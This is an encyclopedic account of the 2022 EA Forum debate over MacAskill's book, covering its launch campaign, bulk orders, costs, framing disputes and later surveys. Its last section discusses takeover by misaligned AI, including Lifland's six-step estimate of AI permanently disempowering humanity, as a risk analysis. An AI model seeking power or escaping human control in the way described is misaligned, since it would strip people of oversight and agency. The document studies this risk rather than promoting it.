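# The Effective Altruism Forum debate over What We Owe the Future, 2022

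## The book and the campaign to launch it

*What We Owe the Future* is a book for general readers by William MacAskill, a Scottish philosopher at the University of Oxford. Basic Books published it in the United States on 16 August 2022. In it, MacAskill argues for longtermism, the view that protecting future generations' interests should be a key moral priority today.

MacAskill co-founded effective altruism, a movement whose members try to do the most good they can with their time and money. He defines it, in a line quoted in the critical essay *What We Owe the Past*, as using "evidence and reason to figure out how to benefit others as much as possible". Early members gave to charities such as those that hand out mosquito nets, reasoning that about $4,000 might save a life. By the summer of 2022, according to Axios' *Effective altruism*, the movement had billionaire donors and a growing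 interest in people who might live thousands of years from now. The donors included Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Sam Bankman-Fried, who ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX.

The EA Forum is the effective altruism movement's main public discussion site, where readers vote posts and comments up or down. Many of its users already held longtermist views in 2022, so they needed little persuading that future people matter. Most of their objections to the book concerned what MacAskill chose to tell readers outside the movement.

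In the book, MacAskill defends a weaker form of longtermism, which makes future generations *a* key priority, while strong longtermism makes them *the* key priority. MacAskill had weighed a similar pair of definitions on the forum in 2019. In Salon's *Selling "longtermism"*, Émile Torres, a former longtermist who became one of the view's most persistent critics, wrote that MacAskill then thought the stronger claim probably right but chose to define longtermism by the weaker one because policymakers, business leaders and much of the public found it attractive. Torres took this for marketing, and MacAskill did give wider public appeal as one of his reasons. The weaker claim is still a real position, and a reader can accept it without ranking future people above the living.

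Longtermists worry most about existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of permanently losing most of humanity's long-term potential. Besides extinction, the forum essay *Response to recent criticisms of longtermism* gives the examples of a collapse from which civilisation never recovers and the permanent worldwide rule of a harmful ideology. Toby Ord, another Oxford philosopher, had covered the subject in *The Precipice* (2020), and MacAskill described his book as a complement to Ord's.

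MacAskill starts from the idea that when people live matters no more to their moral worth than where they live. Two chapters then cover trajectory change, a lasting change in how good the future is, given that civilisation survives. One uses the abolition of slavery as its main example of moral change, and the other covers value lock-in, in which one set of values becomes fixed for a very long time, for example through AI. The next chapters are on extinction, on collapse and recovery, and on stagnation, a long slowdown of technological progress and economic growth that is not caused by a global catastrophe. He then discusses population ethics, particularly whether it is good to bring happy people into existence, and asks whether the future will be good or bad overall. The last chapter gives advice on what to do.

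### Pre-orders and publicity

MacAskill (2022) began the campaign on 30 March 2022 with *Announcing What We Owe The Future*, which told forum users that pre-ordering the book was probably the most useful thing they could do for the launch. He hoped the book would do for future generations what Peter Singer's *Animal Liberation* had done for animals. He wanted it to make the New York Times bestseller list so that journalists and other influential people would talk about it.

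Pre-orders help a book make the Times bestseller list in two ways. The Times counts them as first-week sales, so months of orders count towards the week when a new book has its best chance of making the list. Booksellers also use them to forecast demand. If Amazon and Barnes & Noble think a title is "just another philosophy book", they stock few copies, display it poorly and may run out. Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* had sold out this way after Elon Musk tweeted about it. MacAskill also cited a 2004 study which found that a place on the list raised sales by 57 percent for first-time authors, and by 13 or 14 percent in the first year for books on average. The lower figure fits MacAskill's case better because he had already published *Doing Good Better*, but he also expected a listing to bring press invitations.

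The hardcover cost $30 on Amazon, which one commenter called a lot to ask. Abie Rohrig, who ran the publicity campaign, replied that the publisher set the price, that discounts would probably follow, and that effective altruism groups could use their funding to buy copies for members. Rohrig encouraged people to buy the hardcover because e-books counted only towards a combined bestseller list, where a new title faced more competition. MacAskill offered a Zoom conversation to eight randomly chosen people who had pre-ordered.

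That spring Rohrig also asked forum users for marketing ideas, explaining that until publication the team needed "organic" sales, meaning orders of 20 or fewer copies from individual accounts, and that large giveaways could wait. Users suggested endorsers including David Attenborough and the Obamas, an excerpt in a big newspaper or magazine, a bonus chapter for early buyers, and advertising on climate podcasts. One proposed that anyone who bought more than 25 copies should qualify for a two-day trip to the FTX campus and dinner with MacAskill and Bankman-Fried, but others objected that bulk orders do nothing for a bestseller ranking. Another user asked why the movement should not push harder for a bestseller, and was told that a place on the list was not worth any damage to the movement's reputation.

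Most of the coverage came in August. Gideon Lewis-Kraus profiled MacAskill in the New Yorker, and Time also published a profile. The New York Times ran an essay adapted from the book as the cover story of its Sunday Opinion section, and the BBC published a shorter piece by MacAskill. By 17 August one admirer had counted ten podcast appearances and eleven articles. Three days before the book came out, Axios judged nearly all the coverage positive, although philanthropists were sharply divided over longtermism.

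Forum users who read the comments under the Times essay found a more critical audience. Some commenters did not understand why MacAskill cared only about humans, and others thought concern for the future was too obvious to count as a discovery. Many worried about overpopulation, and one doubted that humanity would outlast the century. One forum user pointed out that people who comment on newspaper articles are a poor sample of those who read them, but few longtermists would have raised these objections.

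On publication day MacAskill opened a question thread on the forum. He wrote that he had put about three and a half times as much of his own work into this book as into *Doing Good Better*, and that the new book's team had at various times included nine other people. Swedish, Dutch and Korean translations were on the way. When a user asked how he would have written the book for effective altruists alone, he replied that it would have been very different, with more numbers, more ranking of priorities and a lot more on AI.

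The advertising annoyed some of the people it reached. In the forum post *Call off the EAs*, Tae passed on a plea from a friend outside the movement who had heard advertisements for the book on two podcasts and then in three YouTube videos in a row. The campaign reminded Tae of Carrick Flynn, a congressional candidate with effective altruist backing whom many Oregon voters had come to see as a front for crypto money. Tae expected intelligent listeners to wonder who was spending so much to advertise a work of philosophy. Rohrig replied that the team had kept its target audience broad to avoid bombarding the same people, and asked for details so that it could adjust the advertisements.

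Other users doubted that a broad audience would be enough. Creators usually record a sponsor's message into the episode, so no software limits how often one person hears it, and anyone who follows several similar shows will hear it on all of them. One commenter had also heard private complaints from other authors about how well funded the launch was. However, Tae's evidence came from a single friend. Someone else in the discussion had discovered effective altruism through MacAskill's interview on NPR, the American public radio network, and had found it an effective invitation.

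### The bestseller list and the bulk orders

MacAskill's *What We Owe The Future* (2022) reached seventh place on the New York Times hardcover non-fiction list. In Britain, where it came out on 1 September, booksellers sold it as a Sunday Times bestseller. Seventh is high for a book of moral philosophy. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book on AI, reached eighth on the same American list in 2025, according to the post *IABIED is on the NYT bestseller list*.

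The Times had printed a dagger next to the title, which indicates that some retailers report receiving bulk orders. A forum user asked how many of the sales came from organisations with ties to MacAskill, or from student groups that those organisations funded. According to a reply posted under Rohrig's user name, preserved in *All of abier's Comments + Replies*, MacAskill was appearing at a couple of events that involved large purchases for attendees, and several university groups had placed large orders in early summer for autumn reading groups. In *WWOTF* (the initials of the book's title), the forum user a_e_r (2022) was planning one such group in July and looking for a syllabus.

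Rohrig wrote that the campaign sought these orders early because the publisher had intended to print no more copies than for a typical philosophy book, and a reprint could take over a month. Overall, Rohrig wrote, such purchases "constituted a minority of sales".

An anonymous user asked whether "a minority" meant anything under 50 percent or closer to 10 or 1 percent. Rohrig did not give a figure in the thread. Another user, A.C.Skraeling, asked whether the movement's central organisations, some of which MacAskill worked for or helped to direct, had repeatedly urged university groups to buy in bulk. A.C.Skraeling also doubted that orders from affiliated groups were the only or best protection against a shortage.

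Rohrig's explanation fits the March announcement, in which MacAskill had asked anyone who wanted 20 or more copies to contact the team. It accounts for the bulk orders but doesn't show how much they affected the ranking. Seventh place would be a fair measure of what ordinary buyers wanted if bulk orders were a few percent of sales, but would mostly measure the movement's own enthusiasm if they were close to half. The Times prints the dagger without a number, so readers can't tell from it how large the share was. Nobody in the discussion produced evidence of anything improper.

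### Hostile articles and the question of who was speaking

A user in the launch-day thread asked how the team planned to handle the attacks that so much attention would bring. MacAskill thought some critics were worth answering and named the philosopher Kieran Setiya, who had reviewed the book. When a critic was clearly misrepresenting the view, he thought it was often best not to engage. The user asked who would find the misrepresentation clear, arguing that if only effective altruists could see it, silence would let it spread and outsiders might take the silence as an admission. Torres had just published another attack in Salon, and the user urged MacAskill or another prominent longtermist to submit a reply there.

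Torres's next article for Salon, on 10 September, was about the campaign. Torres argued that longtermists had first courted billionaires and governments and were now selling a softened version of their creed to the public. As evidence, Torres cited the book's omission of the enormous populations of digital people that MacAskill had discussed in a 2021 academic paper. MacAskill had told Reddit users that he wanted to cover digital minds but ran out of space. Torres guessed that MacAskill feared sounding strange. The book does omit these populations, but Torres offered no direct evidence of MacAskill's motive.

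In November the team did answer a critic. Torres (2022), in *What "longtermism" gets wrong about climate change*, an article for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, alleged that MacAskill had never consulted five of the climate experts he thanked in the book. John Halstead, a member of the book team, protested in *A letter to the Bulletin of Atomic Scientists* that the team had shown the magazine this was false before publication. In a comment below the article, the team said it had asked 106 experts for feedback and had contacted all five, one of whom had no time to advise and was thanked by mistake. The editors refused to correct the article or apologise, and replied that an editor's note already provided balance.

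That refusal supports MacAskill's doubts about engaging. But another comment under the same article took Torres's side on a substantive point. MacAskill had written that even fifteen degrees of warming would not pass lethal limits for crops in most regions. The commenter objected that, according to MacAskill's source, crops die at about 45 to 47°C, but heat of only 30 to 34°C at flowering time can destroy nearly the whole yield. Ignoring hostile writers would mean missing criticisms like this one.

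In the launch-day thread, one user asked MacAskill whether he saw himself as a representative of longtermism or as an independent scholar. He answered that he spoke only for himself unless he was explicitly describing other people's ideas, and that he disliked the suggestion that there was a single effective altruist view. He also knew that many people would take his words as the movement's, more so after the profiles in the New Yorker and Time. He said he had no settled policy for dealing with this and decided case by case, and he asked for advice.

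The campaign made it hard for MacAskill to keep up the role of independent scholar. Forum users had pre-ordered the book to help the movement, the movement's student groups were buying copies by the box, and Axios had introduced him as effective altruism's leading thinker. Much of the argument over the book's emphasis depends on whether he was writing as a scholar or as the movement's spokesman. A scholar may give most space to whatever he finds interesting or neglected, but readers will assume that a spokesman gives it to what the movement thinks most urgent.

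### What the campaign cost and whom it reached

The best-known figure for the campaign's cost, $10 million, comes from Torres, whose Bulletin article of November 2022 referred to a promotional budget of roughly that size. A month later, in Truthdig's *The Grift Brothers*, Torres gave a more cautious version and attributed it to an unnamed person with direct knowledge of the matter. According to this person, MacAskill had hired several publicity firms, one for $12,000 a month. The same person said his team had "floated" a ceiling of $10 million, thanks partly to money from Moskovitz, but this does not establish how much was spent.

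Forum users questioned the claim in 2023. One calculated that at $12,000 a month, it would take nearly 140 firms, each working for six months, to spend $10 million, and suspected that somebody had added a zero or two. This rules out publicity firms as the main expense, but the team was also paying for podcast and YouTube sponsorships, which can cost far more. Another user noted that the publisher might have covered part of the promotion. A third called it strange that millions had been spent on the book, but then found no source other than Torres and told readers to disregard the comment until another source turned up.

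Grant records show much smaller sums. Open Philanthropy, the foundation through which Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna do much of their giving, recommended $80,500 for an essay contest on the book, to cover prizes, judges, book distribution and marketing. According to Longterm Wiki's *Effective Ventures Foundation USA — Support for What We Owe The Future*, it recommended a further $75,617 in March 2023 to repay student organisers who bought copies for reading groups and club events, and made a separate grant for the same purpose in Britain.

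The two known amounts come to about $156,000, which is under 2 percent of Torres's figure but still large compared with the support for similar books. The same foundation gave $17,000 towards publicity for Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible*, a book on the risks of advanced AI, according to Longterm Wiki's *Press Shop — Support for Human Compatible*. Open Philanthropy recommended $45,000 for a publicity assistant on Richard Fisher's *The Long View*. The two known amounts for MacAskill's book did not pay for his publicity firms or podcast advertising, so the campaign cost at least $156,000 or so, and the total is unknown.

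The campaign's reach is also hard to measure. A bestseller list ranks a book's weekly sales against those of other books, but doesn't show how many copies were sold or how many readers changed their career or donations because of the book. In *Copies sold of What We Owe the Future*, a forum user asked for a rough sales figure or, failing that, a way to estimate one. The NPR interview brought at least one person to effective altruism, but that case doesn't show how often the publicity had this effect.

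FTX collapsed in November 2022, after the exchange had moved roughly $10 billion to Bankman-Fried's own trading firm. MacAskill resigned as an unpaid adviser to the FTX Future Fund, the company's longtermist grant-making arm, and wrote that he was ashamed if the goodwill his ideas had lent the company had helped to hide fraud. Journalists who had presented him in August as the author of a hopeful book now asked what he had known about his donor. A critic wrote in *Fraud, Lies, Exploitation and Eugenic Fantasies*, published by Truthdig, that the launch had been the movement's great opportunity to win over the public but had backfired.

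## Future generations or near-term danger as the opening argument

MacAskill's book opens with the moral case for future people and turns to extinction later. Months before it came out, some forum users were already arguing that newcomers should hear about the danger first. They thought that AI or an engineered pandemic could well kill people alive in 2022, and that nobody needs moral philosophy to want to prevent that. The dispute was partly about persuasion and partly about whether someone who cares only about people alive today has good reason to put existential risk first.

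### Nanda's two probabilities

In February 2022 Neel Nanda, an AI safety researcher who had recently joined the AI company Anthropic, proposed an introduction to effective altruism that left out most of the philosophy. It relied on the claims that AI has at least a 1 percent chance of causing human extinction within his lifetime and that pandemics, especially engineered ones, have at least a 0.1 percent chance. He argued that accepting either claim is enough to justify most of what the movement asks people to do. He deliberately set both thresholds low, and his own estimate for AI was 10 to 20 percent.

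Nanda himself worked full time on reducing the risk from AI, although he did not really consider himself a longtermist. He doubted total utilitarianism, the view that the best outcome is the one with the largest sum of wellbeing, and he cared more about living people than about distant generations. He also thought listeners would accept only so many strange ideas in one conversation. The two probabilities are already strange, and each further premise risks losing the listener. Someone who accepts the philosophy but rejects the probabilities will disagree with most of the movement's recommendations anyway.

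One commenter objected that a large problem isn't worth working on unless someone has a good plan for reducing it. Many specialists in AI and biological risk believe that careless work makes matters worse. The commenter added that the pitch gives campaigners against factory farming, which is also important and neglected, no reason to switch, and that it treats everyone who works on other causes as marginal to the movement. Nanda conceded the point about tractability. On the other causes, he replied that most people who wrote introductory courses were longtermists trying to recruit for AI and pandemic work, and that he was advising them on how to do it better.

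Another commenter, Derek Shiller, thought 1 percent was the wrong number to use because a career in AI safety prevents extinction only if that one person's work makes the difference, and the chance of that is tiny. Nanda asked what Shiller would then tell people who work on climate change. Shiller answered that each of them can reduce the damage a little, whereas humanity either survives or doesn't. A third user pointed out that voting is just as all-or-nothing, and plenty of people think it worthwhile.

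Others estimated the cost per life saved by reducing extinction risk. One supposed that $100 billion would cut the chance of extinction by 0.1 percentage points and, counting seven generations of 8 billion people, arrived at about $1,780 per life. A good malaria charity saves a life for about $4,500. But if only the 8 billion people now alive count, the same assumptions give $12,500 per life, which is more than the malaria charity needs. Thomas Kwa replied that the reduction would cost less than $10 billion, which brings the figure below $1,250 per life and makes reducing extinction risk cheaper again, though nobody could check either estimate. Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, added that he expected the world to spend about $100 billion on these risks over the next century whatever he did, so the best opportunities would already be funded without a new donor's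 money.

### Alexander's arithmetic

On 6 April, the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander (2022) made much the same case as Nanda in *"Long-Termism" vs. "Existential Risk"*, a post about a third as long. When a commenter mentioned Nanda's post, Alexander apologised for accidentally plagiarising it.

Alexander began with a forecast by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, who gave transformative AI (AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did) a 10 percent chance of arriving by 2031 and a 50 percent chance by 2052. If she was right, misaligned AI might kill anyone under about 50, along with everyone they know. He thought it inefficient to warn people of such a danger by first asking them to value their descendants in the year 30,000 as much as themselves. It also lets critics complain that longtermists neglect people who are suffering now. Talking about existential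 risk leads directly to the most important question, whether the danger is real. He made an exception for philosophers, who he thought should say so if longtermism motivates them.

Alexander then looked for cases in which counting future people would change a decision. Suppose a donor can either rescue 1 billion people from poverty for certain or remove a 1 percent chance of a nuclear war that would kill all 10 billion people on Earth. If poverty is a tenth as bad as death, the two options are equally good for people alive today:

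- Ending poverty: 1 billion × 0.1 = the equivalent of 100 million deaths averted.
- Preventing the war: 10 billion × 0.01 = 100 million deaths averted on average.

Preventing the war is far better if the donor also counts the generations who would never be born after it. However, Alexander admitted that he had to invent the certain rescue of a billion people to make the two choices equal without counting those generations, and that real donors almost never have such an option.

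His other calculation used realistic prices. With about 7 billion people alive, cutting the chance of apocalypse by one in a million saves 7,000 lives on average. Saving that many through the charities recommended by GiveWell, which looks for the most cost-effective ones, would cost about $30 million. A donor who counts only the living should prefer existential risk work if $30 million buys more than a one-in-a-million reduction. Alexander thought, without giving an estimate, that it could probably buy much more, so longtermists and thoughtful "short-termists" would nearly always fund the same projects.

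Commenters identified several cases where concern for future generations and concern about near-term danger would lead to different priorities. A pandemic that kills 99 percent of people is almost as bad for the living as one that kills everybody, but only the second prevents future generations from existing. Bunkers and plans for rebuilding civilisation therefore make much more sense to a longtermist. Someone who thinks AI has a one-in-a-thousand chance of ending humanity within 30 years can also still make it their top priority on longtermist grounds. The appeal to personal survival requires a much higher probability, and one commenter called the arguments for such estimates brittle.

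The commenters had only their own experience for judging which argument was more persuasive, and their experiences conflicted. One who often talked with newcomers found that they took longtermism seriously more readily than the idea that AI might kill them. Another had met many students who had serious reservations about longtermism as a philosophy but were happy to help prevent disasters in the next hundred years.

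### MacAskill's reply

MacAskill replied in a long comment under Alexander's post, after the first reviews and profiles of his book had appeared. He wanted the movement to promote both ideas and see which caught on. He thought it was very hard to predict which message would work without testing them, because audiences differ and small changes in wording matter. For example, people who respond well to "future generations" may be put off by "the unborn". He also thought experts find it hard to imagine hearing their own ideas for the first time.

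He suspected that it was, if anything, easier to persuade people of the weaker form of longtermism. His main evidence was a set of message tests by Rethink Priorities, a research organisation with close ties to effective altruism. He reported that longtermism and existential risk were about equally popular with the educated public in these tests. The three most popular messages were a call to prepare for pandemics and other threats to humanity's long-term future, a warning that one's children or grandchildren would probably face such a threat, and a statement that people should ensure a good future for their great-grandchildren's generation. The terms "global catastrophic risk" and "long-term risk" did better than "existential risk".

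But Rethink Priorities had not tested any message about AI. In a separate question about which dangers governments should prepare for, AI ranked last of about ten, though MacAskill agreed that this result did not mean much. He also cited the book's mostly friendly press and the many people on Twitter who dismissed AI risk as a worry for "tech bros" or a doomsday cult. That hostility mattered because he, like most people who worked on existential risk, thought most of the risk came from AI.

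One reader drew the opposite conclusion, that the same results favoured Alexander. The first two of the three winning messages are mainly about risk, and the reader suspected that even the third appealed to people because of its phrase about ensuring a good future. But the first message mentions both a pandemic and the long-term future, so it is unclear from its score which of them people liked. The reader couldn't find the data on Rethink's website and asked for a link.

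MacAskill's deeper objection did not depend on polling. He got nervous about any plan to promote something other than what its supporters fundamentally believe. People who have taken up a goal can change their methods when circumstances change, but people who have taken up only a method may cling to it or misapply it. Tell people to eat less meat for their health, for instance, and they may replace beef with chicken, which does nothing for the animals. He saw three ways in which leading with near-term danger could go wrong:

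- The movement might neglect other ways to improve the long-term future, such as stopping people from using well-behaved AI to lock in bad values.
- People who care mainly about their own generation might decide that the benefits of AI outweigh the danger, and try to speed it up.
- AI progress might slow down for ten years. Recruits who had joined out of fear would then drift away, and those who had raised the alarm would lose credibility.

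The third has not happened, because AI has advanced much faster since 2022. The second is a more serious problem for Nanda's approach. In a later exchange with him, Matthew Barnett argued that a long pause in AI development looks bad to anyone who counts only living people, because AI might cure the diseases that would otherwise kill them and their families. Barnett's example was a 1 to 2 percent risk of extinction, which meets Nanda's threshold. A newcomer could therefore accept Nanda's claim about AI and still want AI sooner. Nanda agreed that long pauses have much greater downsides on a non-longtermist view, but he doubted that they were achievable and thought most other safety measures involved a much smaller trade-off.

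*We should say more than x-risk is high*, a later forum post, sides with MacAskill and recommends arguing from both future generations and near-term danger, because either the situation or the movement's priorities could change. One commenter told MacAskill that nobody will work on AI risk without accepting the arguments about AI, so starting with longtermism only adds a step. The commenter wanted people who agreed about the danger to feel welcome whatever they thought about 10^30 future people. The better opening depends partly on its purpose. The extra step is a drawback when recruiting AI researchers, but a book meant to change how society thinks about its descendants can hardly leave it out.

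### Whether present lives are enough

Two days before the book's American publication, the forecaster Eli Lifland (2022) tested the claim that present lives are reason enough to prioritize existential risks, in *Prioritizing x-risks may require caring about future people*. He found it suspicious that people who care equally about future generations and people who ignore them should end up in the same job. His rough estimates count only the living and convert benefits to animals into human lives.

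| Spending on | Cost per life, or equivalent, saved |
|---|---|
| Existential risk in general | $125 to $1,250 |
| Existential risk from AI | $375 |
| Animal welfare | $450 |
| Existential risk from pandemics | $1,000 |
| Nuclear war | $1,250 |
| Global health | $4,500 |

For AI, he assumed that $100 million a year for 30 years would remove a hundredth of a 10 percent risk. That comes to $3 billion for 8 million lives, or $375 each. The pandemic figure is shakier. Lifland started from a published estimate that implied about $104,000 per life. Because that estimate was presented as conservative, he made it roughly a hundred times more favourable. He made only a tenfold adjustment when he used the same estimate for nuclear war. With the hundredfold adjustment, preventing nuclear war would cost $125 per life and match the best figure in the table, even though such a war would probably leave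 survivors.

Lifland concluded that existential risk work was competitive on these terms but not clearly the best option, since the estimates could easily be wrong by a factor of ten or more. He also checked Alexander's break-even price of $30 million for a one-in-a-million reduction in risk, which is equivalent to $3 billion for a reduction of 0.01 percentage points. A proposed fund for existential risk projects hoped to pay between $100 million and $1 billion for a reduction of that size. Alexander's price was only three times the top of that range, too close for him to say that the money could "probably" do much better.

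Most of the corrections from commenters made spending on existential risk look less cost-effective. One noted that the first row of the table came from what the fund was willing to pay, which doesn't prove that opportunities existed at that price. Another pointed out that people now alive will age and die over the century, so a catastrophe in 2090 would take far fewer years of life from them than Lifland had assumed. Todd guessed that after the first billion dollars, further spending would be 10 to 100 times less effective. That would raise Lifland's AI estimate to between $3,750 and $37,500 per life, which is at best slightly cheaper than global health.

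Alexander replied that ordinary people don't think like this and wouldn't consult a table to choose between saving everyone they love and giving chickens bigger cages. But he also said that his own longtermism came down to a feeling that human extinction would be extra bad, even compared with many billions of deaths. Lifland noticed that the original post left out this reason. He thought anyone asking people to devote their careers to these risks should give them the real reasons, and he found the pitch more honest with that one included. He advised describing the risks first, making clear that many of them are near, and then explaining that part of the reason to prevent them is the long future humanity could have. Todd favoured the same order.

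The journalist Matthew Yglesias thought the word "longtermist" caused confusion. In *What's long-term about "longtermism"?*, written for his newsletter Slow Boring after reading MacAskill's book, he observed that people who worried about AI were predicting a serious chance of extinction within 20 to 40 years. That prediction is controversial, but the view that humanity should try to avoid extinction is not. He compared the people worried about AI to a charity worker who, while handing out bed nets, discovers a new malaria parasite that could wipe out humanity. The worker would need to convince people that the parasite exists, but could leave out the philosophy of charity.

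One forum user answered that longtermism is a moral view about everyone who might ever live, regardless of what its supporters work on. Nanda replied that the word had also become the name of a group of people who worry about AI and pandemics. Yglesias was writing about the group, and his point holds for public policy because a government can justify spending more on these risks for its own citizens' sake.

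The choice between these opening arguments doesn't settle what an individual should do. Yglesias called the question of priorities "a little bit fake" because most people soon run out of useful things to do about AI. He said that filling all five of his weekly columns with AI would help nobody, whereas he could always give more to global health. Lifland accepted this for Yglesias but not for people choosing a career, who have to pick one problem over another. Yglesias agreed that his reasoning didn't apply to them, but he found the movement's focus on careers eccentric, since most people are too old to be choosing one.

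### What later surveys found

Some of the movement's recruiters moved towards Nanda's position before there was much evidence about what the public preferred. Claire Zabel (2023), in *EA and longtermism not a crux for saving the world*, urged people who prioritised existential risk to recruit by talking more about the risks and transformative technology, and less about effective altruism and longtermism. The proposal *Experiments to test EA longtermist framings and branding* criticised the debate for still resting largely on speculation.

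The resulting studies appeared in November 2024 as *Testing Framings of EA and Longtermism*. In one of them, Rethink Priorities divided about 2,100 American adults into three groups, which rated either the names of nine ideas, descriptions of them, or both. Longtermism did poorly in every group, and people chose it as their least favourite idea more often than any other. The organisation then asked about 1,200 British adults to rate names with descriptions on a seven-point scale. AI safety averaged 6.00, global catastrophic risk reduction 5.95, effective giving 5.65 and longtermism 4.75. The researchers estimated that about 78 percent of people would rate AI safety above longtermism.

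These results count against MacAskill's hunch that longtermism was easier to promote, and suggest that by 2024 AI was not the handicap he had feared. Longtermism's score of 4.75 was still above the midpoint of the scale, so the average respondent mildly liked it. The American study described longtermism as concern for a future "potentially hundreds or thousands of years away", and a warmer wording about grandchildren might have scored better. Rethink Priorities called the studies pilots and warned against reading too much into them.

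The results do support MacAskill's warning about armchair predictions. The researchers had opened six questions about them on a forecasting site, and the forecasters got four wrong. For example, they predicted that the British would prefer effective giving to AI safety.

People may also like AI safety as a cause without responding well to a warning that AI might kill them. In a third study, of about 1,400 Americans, Rethink Priorities described eight causes in either moderate or more controversial terms. For AI, the moderate version mentioned research and regulation, and the more controversial one mentioned human extinction. People generally preferred the moderate wording across the causes, although the size of the difference varied a great deal.

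A more direct test counted against Alexander's approach. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, asked 1,063 Americans which of 18 messages about AI would make them most likely to act, for example by signing a petition. Respondents saw the messages four at a time and picked the most and least compelling. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children, and existential risk came last of six themes. Two of the authors work for the Seismic Foundation, and the paper argues for a campaign built on everyday harms. The method only ranks messages against one another, and none of them was about future generations. Still, the result is some evidence against the idea that the threat of death moves the public more than the threat of unemployment.

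Nanda, however, had in mind a conversation of at least ten minutes with someone interested. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, studied an event closer to that. Nate Soares, a co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gave a short talk at Harvard on the danger from AI, then discussed it with Greg Kestin and the audience for about 50 minutes. Among the 89 people who completed surveys before and after, the median estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or something similarly bad, if companies proceeded largely unimpeded, rose from about 50 to about 70 percent. Of the 15 who had previously heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them.

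The attendees had chosen a talk with an alarming title, and one of the researchers gave it. Even so, the event suggests that the danger-first argument can move willing newcomers without appealing to distant generations. Most people would also be newcomers to effective altruism. In *Pulse 2024*, Rethink Priorities estimated that at most 2 percent of American adults knew what it was, although 12 percent said they had heard of it.

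None of these studies compares the two openings directly. That would require giving some newcomers the argument from future generations and others the argument from near-term danger, then seeing what each group did. In 2024, Rethink Priorities said it hoped to run a similar study, showing each participant a single realistic advertisement for effective altruism and measuring interest in joining a mailing list.

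## How likely AI takeover is, and how prominent the book made it

In an endnote to *What We Owe the Future* (note 2.22, page 274), MacAskill puts the chance of misaligned AI takeover this century at around 3 percent. In such a takeover, AI systems with goals their makers did not intend would permanently take power from humanity. He adds that most of the risk comes from scenarios in which great powers are in a hot or cold war.

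In the main text, MacAskill discusses AI in the chapter on value lock-in. He starts on page 83 with the danger that people will use well-behaved AI to entrench their own values, then turns to takeover. He thinks it is a mistake to group takeover with other extinction risks, because some takeovers would leave humans alive and, in any case, the AI systems would continue civilisation. He calls it an open question how good or bad their civilisation would be.

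The forecaster Eli Lifland reviewed the book on the forum on 1 September 2022. He thought MacAskill should have put AI takeover first, because nobody yet knew how to make a highly capable AI do what its makers intended. He was 90 percent confident that the vast majority of takeovers would either cause extinction or ruin humanity's prospects just as thoroughly. He put the probability of a takeover this century at 35 percent, nearly twelve times MacAskill's estimate.

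### Timing and control

Part of that gap came from timing. MacAskill never states directly in the book how likely he thinks transformative AI is, so Lifland inferred it from the same endnote. In it, MacAskill gives a 30 percent chance to a century of faster-than-exponential growth, "perhaps driven by advances in artificial intelligence". Lifland assumed that nearly all of this 30 percent depended on transformative AI, added the 3 percent for takeover, and arrived at about 33 percent by 2100. He had missed this evidence until someone commented on his draft.

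Lifland put the chance of transformative AI by 2100 at 80 percent. He relied partly on a deliberately demanding scenario in Ajeya Cotra's forecast, in which developers need as much computation as all the animals in history performed. Even in that scenario, Cotra's method gave a 50 percent chance by 2100. Lifland also noted that AI tools were already making programmers slightly more productive, which could speed up AI research.

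If takeover requires transformative AI, MacAskill's numbers imply about a 9 percent chance of takeover if such AI arrives (3 divided by 33), and Lifland's imply about 44 percent (35 divided by 80). Their estimates differed by a factor of 2.4 for transformative AI arriving this century and by a factor of almost 5 for people then losing control of it. One commenter noticed the 9 percent and calculated that MacAskill's own views could put him in contention for a prize from the FTX Future Fund, which he advised. The fund was offering prizes for good arguments that the equivalent risk by 2070 was below 7 percent.

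### Carlsmith's six steps

Lifland took his method from Joseph Carlsmith's *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, written for Open Philanthropy. Carlsmith called his views personal and "rough, unstable". The report concerns AI that outperforms people at tasks important for gaining power, makes plans and acts on them, and understands the world well enough for those plans to overpower humans. Carlsmith divided the path to catastrophe into six steps and estimated the probability of each, assuming the earlier ones had happened. Lifland kept the steps but moved the deadline from 2070 to 2100.

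| Step | Lifland's estimate | Chance of getting this far |
|---|---|---|
| People can build such AI at a feasible cost by 2100 | 80% | 80% |
| They have strong incentives to build and deploy it | 85% | 68% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than power-seeking ones that look attractive | 75% | 51% |
| Some deployed systems seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 90% | 46% |
| AI permanently disempowers all of humanity | 80% | 37% |
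| This amounts to an existential catastrophe | 95% | 35% |

Lifland saw an incentive to build more general and independent AI systems, because such systems had tended to be more useful. He was pessimistic about alignment, the work of making AI pursue its makers' intended goals, because he worried in general about controlling anything much more capable than oneself. He compared this to a child hiring an adult to run the child's company. His main hope was that weaker AI could do much of the research needed to align stronger AI.

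He expected that if one company deployed a misaligned system, others probably would too, because they would all face the same technical problem. He also expected the systems to become more numerous and more capable. He thought few systems could do a trillion dollars' worth of damage without also being able to overpower humanity, though an early disaster might still shock people into action. As for the last step, he thought most goals an AI might pursue would leave a world with almost nothing humans value.

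Lifland first calculated 44 percent because he had left out one of the two factors of 0.8. In the original post, he lowered this to 40 percent because many people he respected gave lower figures. A reader multiplied the six numbers again and got 35 percent. Lifland corrected the post but used 35 percent for both his calculation and his overall judgement, so he no longer adjusted for other people's views. Another user found it embarrassing that the review had collected more than 200 points and about 30 comments before anyone caught the mistake.

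A user called titotal had a more basic objection. The six questions cover matters as different as software engineering and a war between humans and machines, yet Lifland had answered all of them with figures between 75 and 95 percent. Titotal argued that plausible answers for speculative events range from one in a billion to near certainty, so it would be strange for all six to fall so close together. Lifland replied that Carlsmith had split a danger he already considered plausible into steps that must all happen. Lifland argued that people hesitate to give every step a high probability even when they should, so multiplying their cautious estimates makes the overall probability too low. Titotal countered that a bias could just as easily run the other way at each step.

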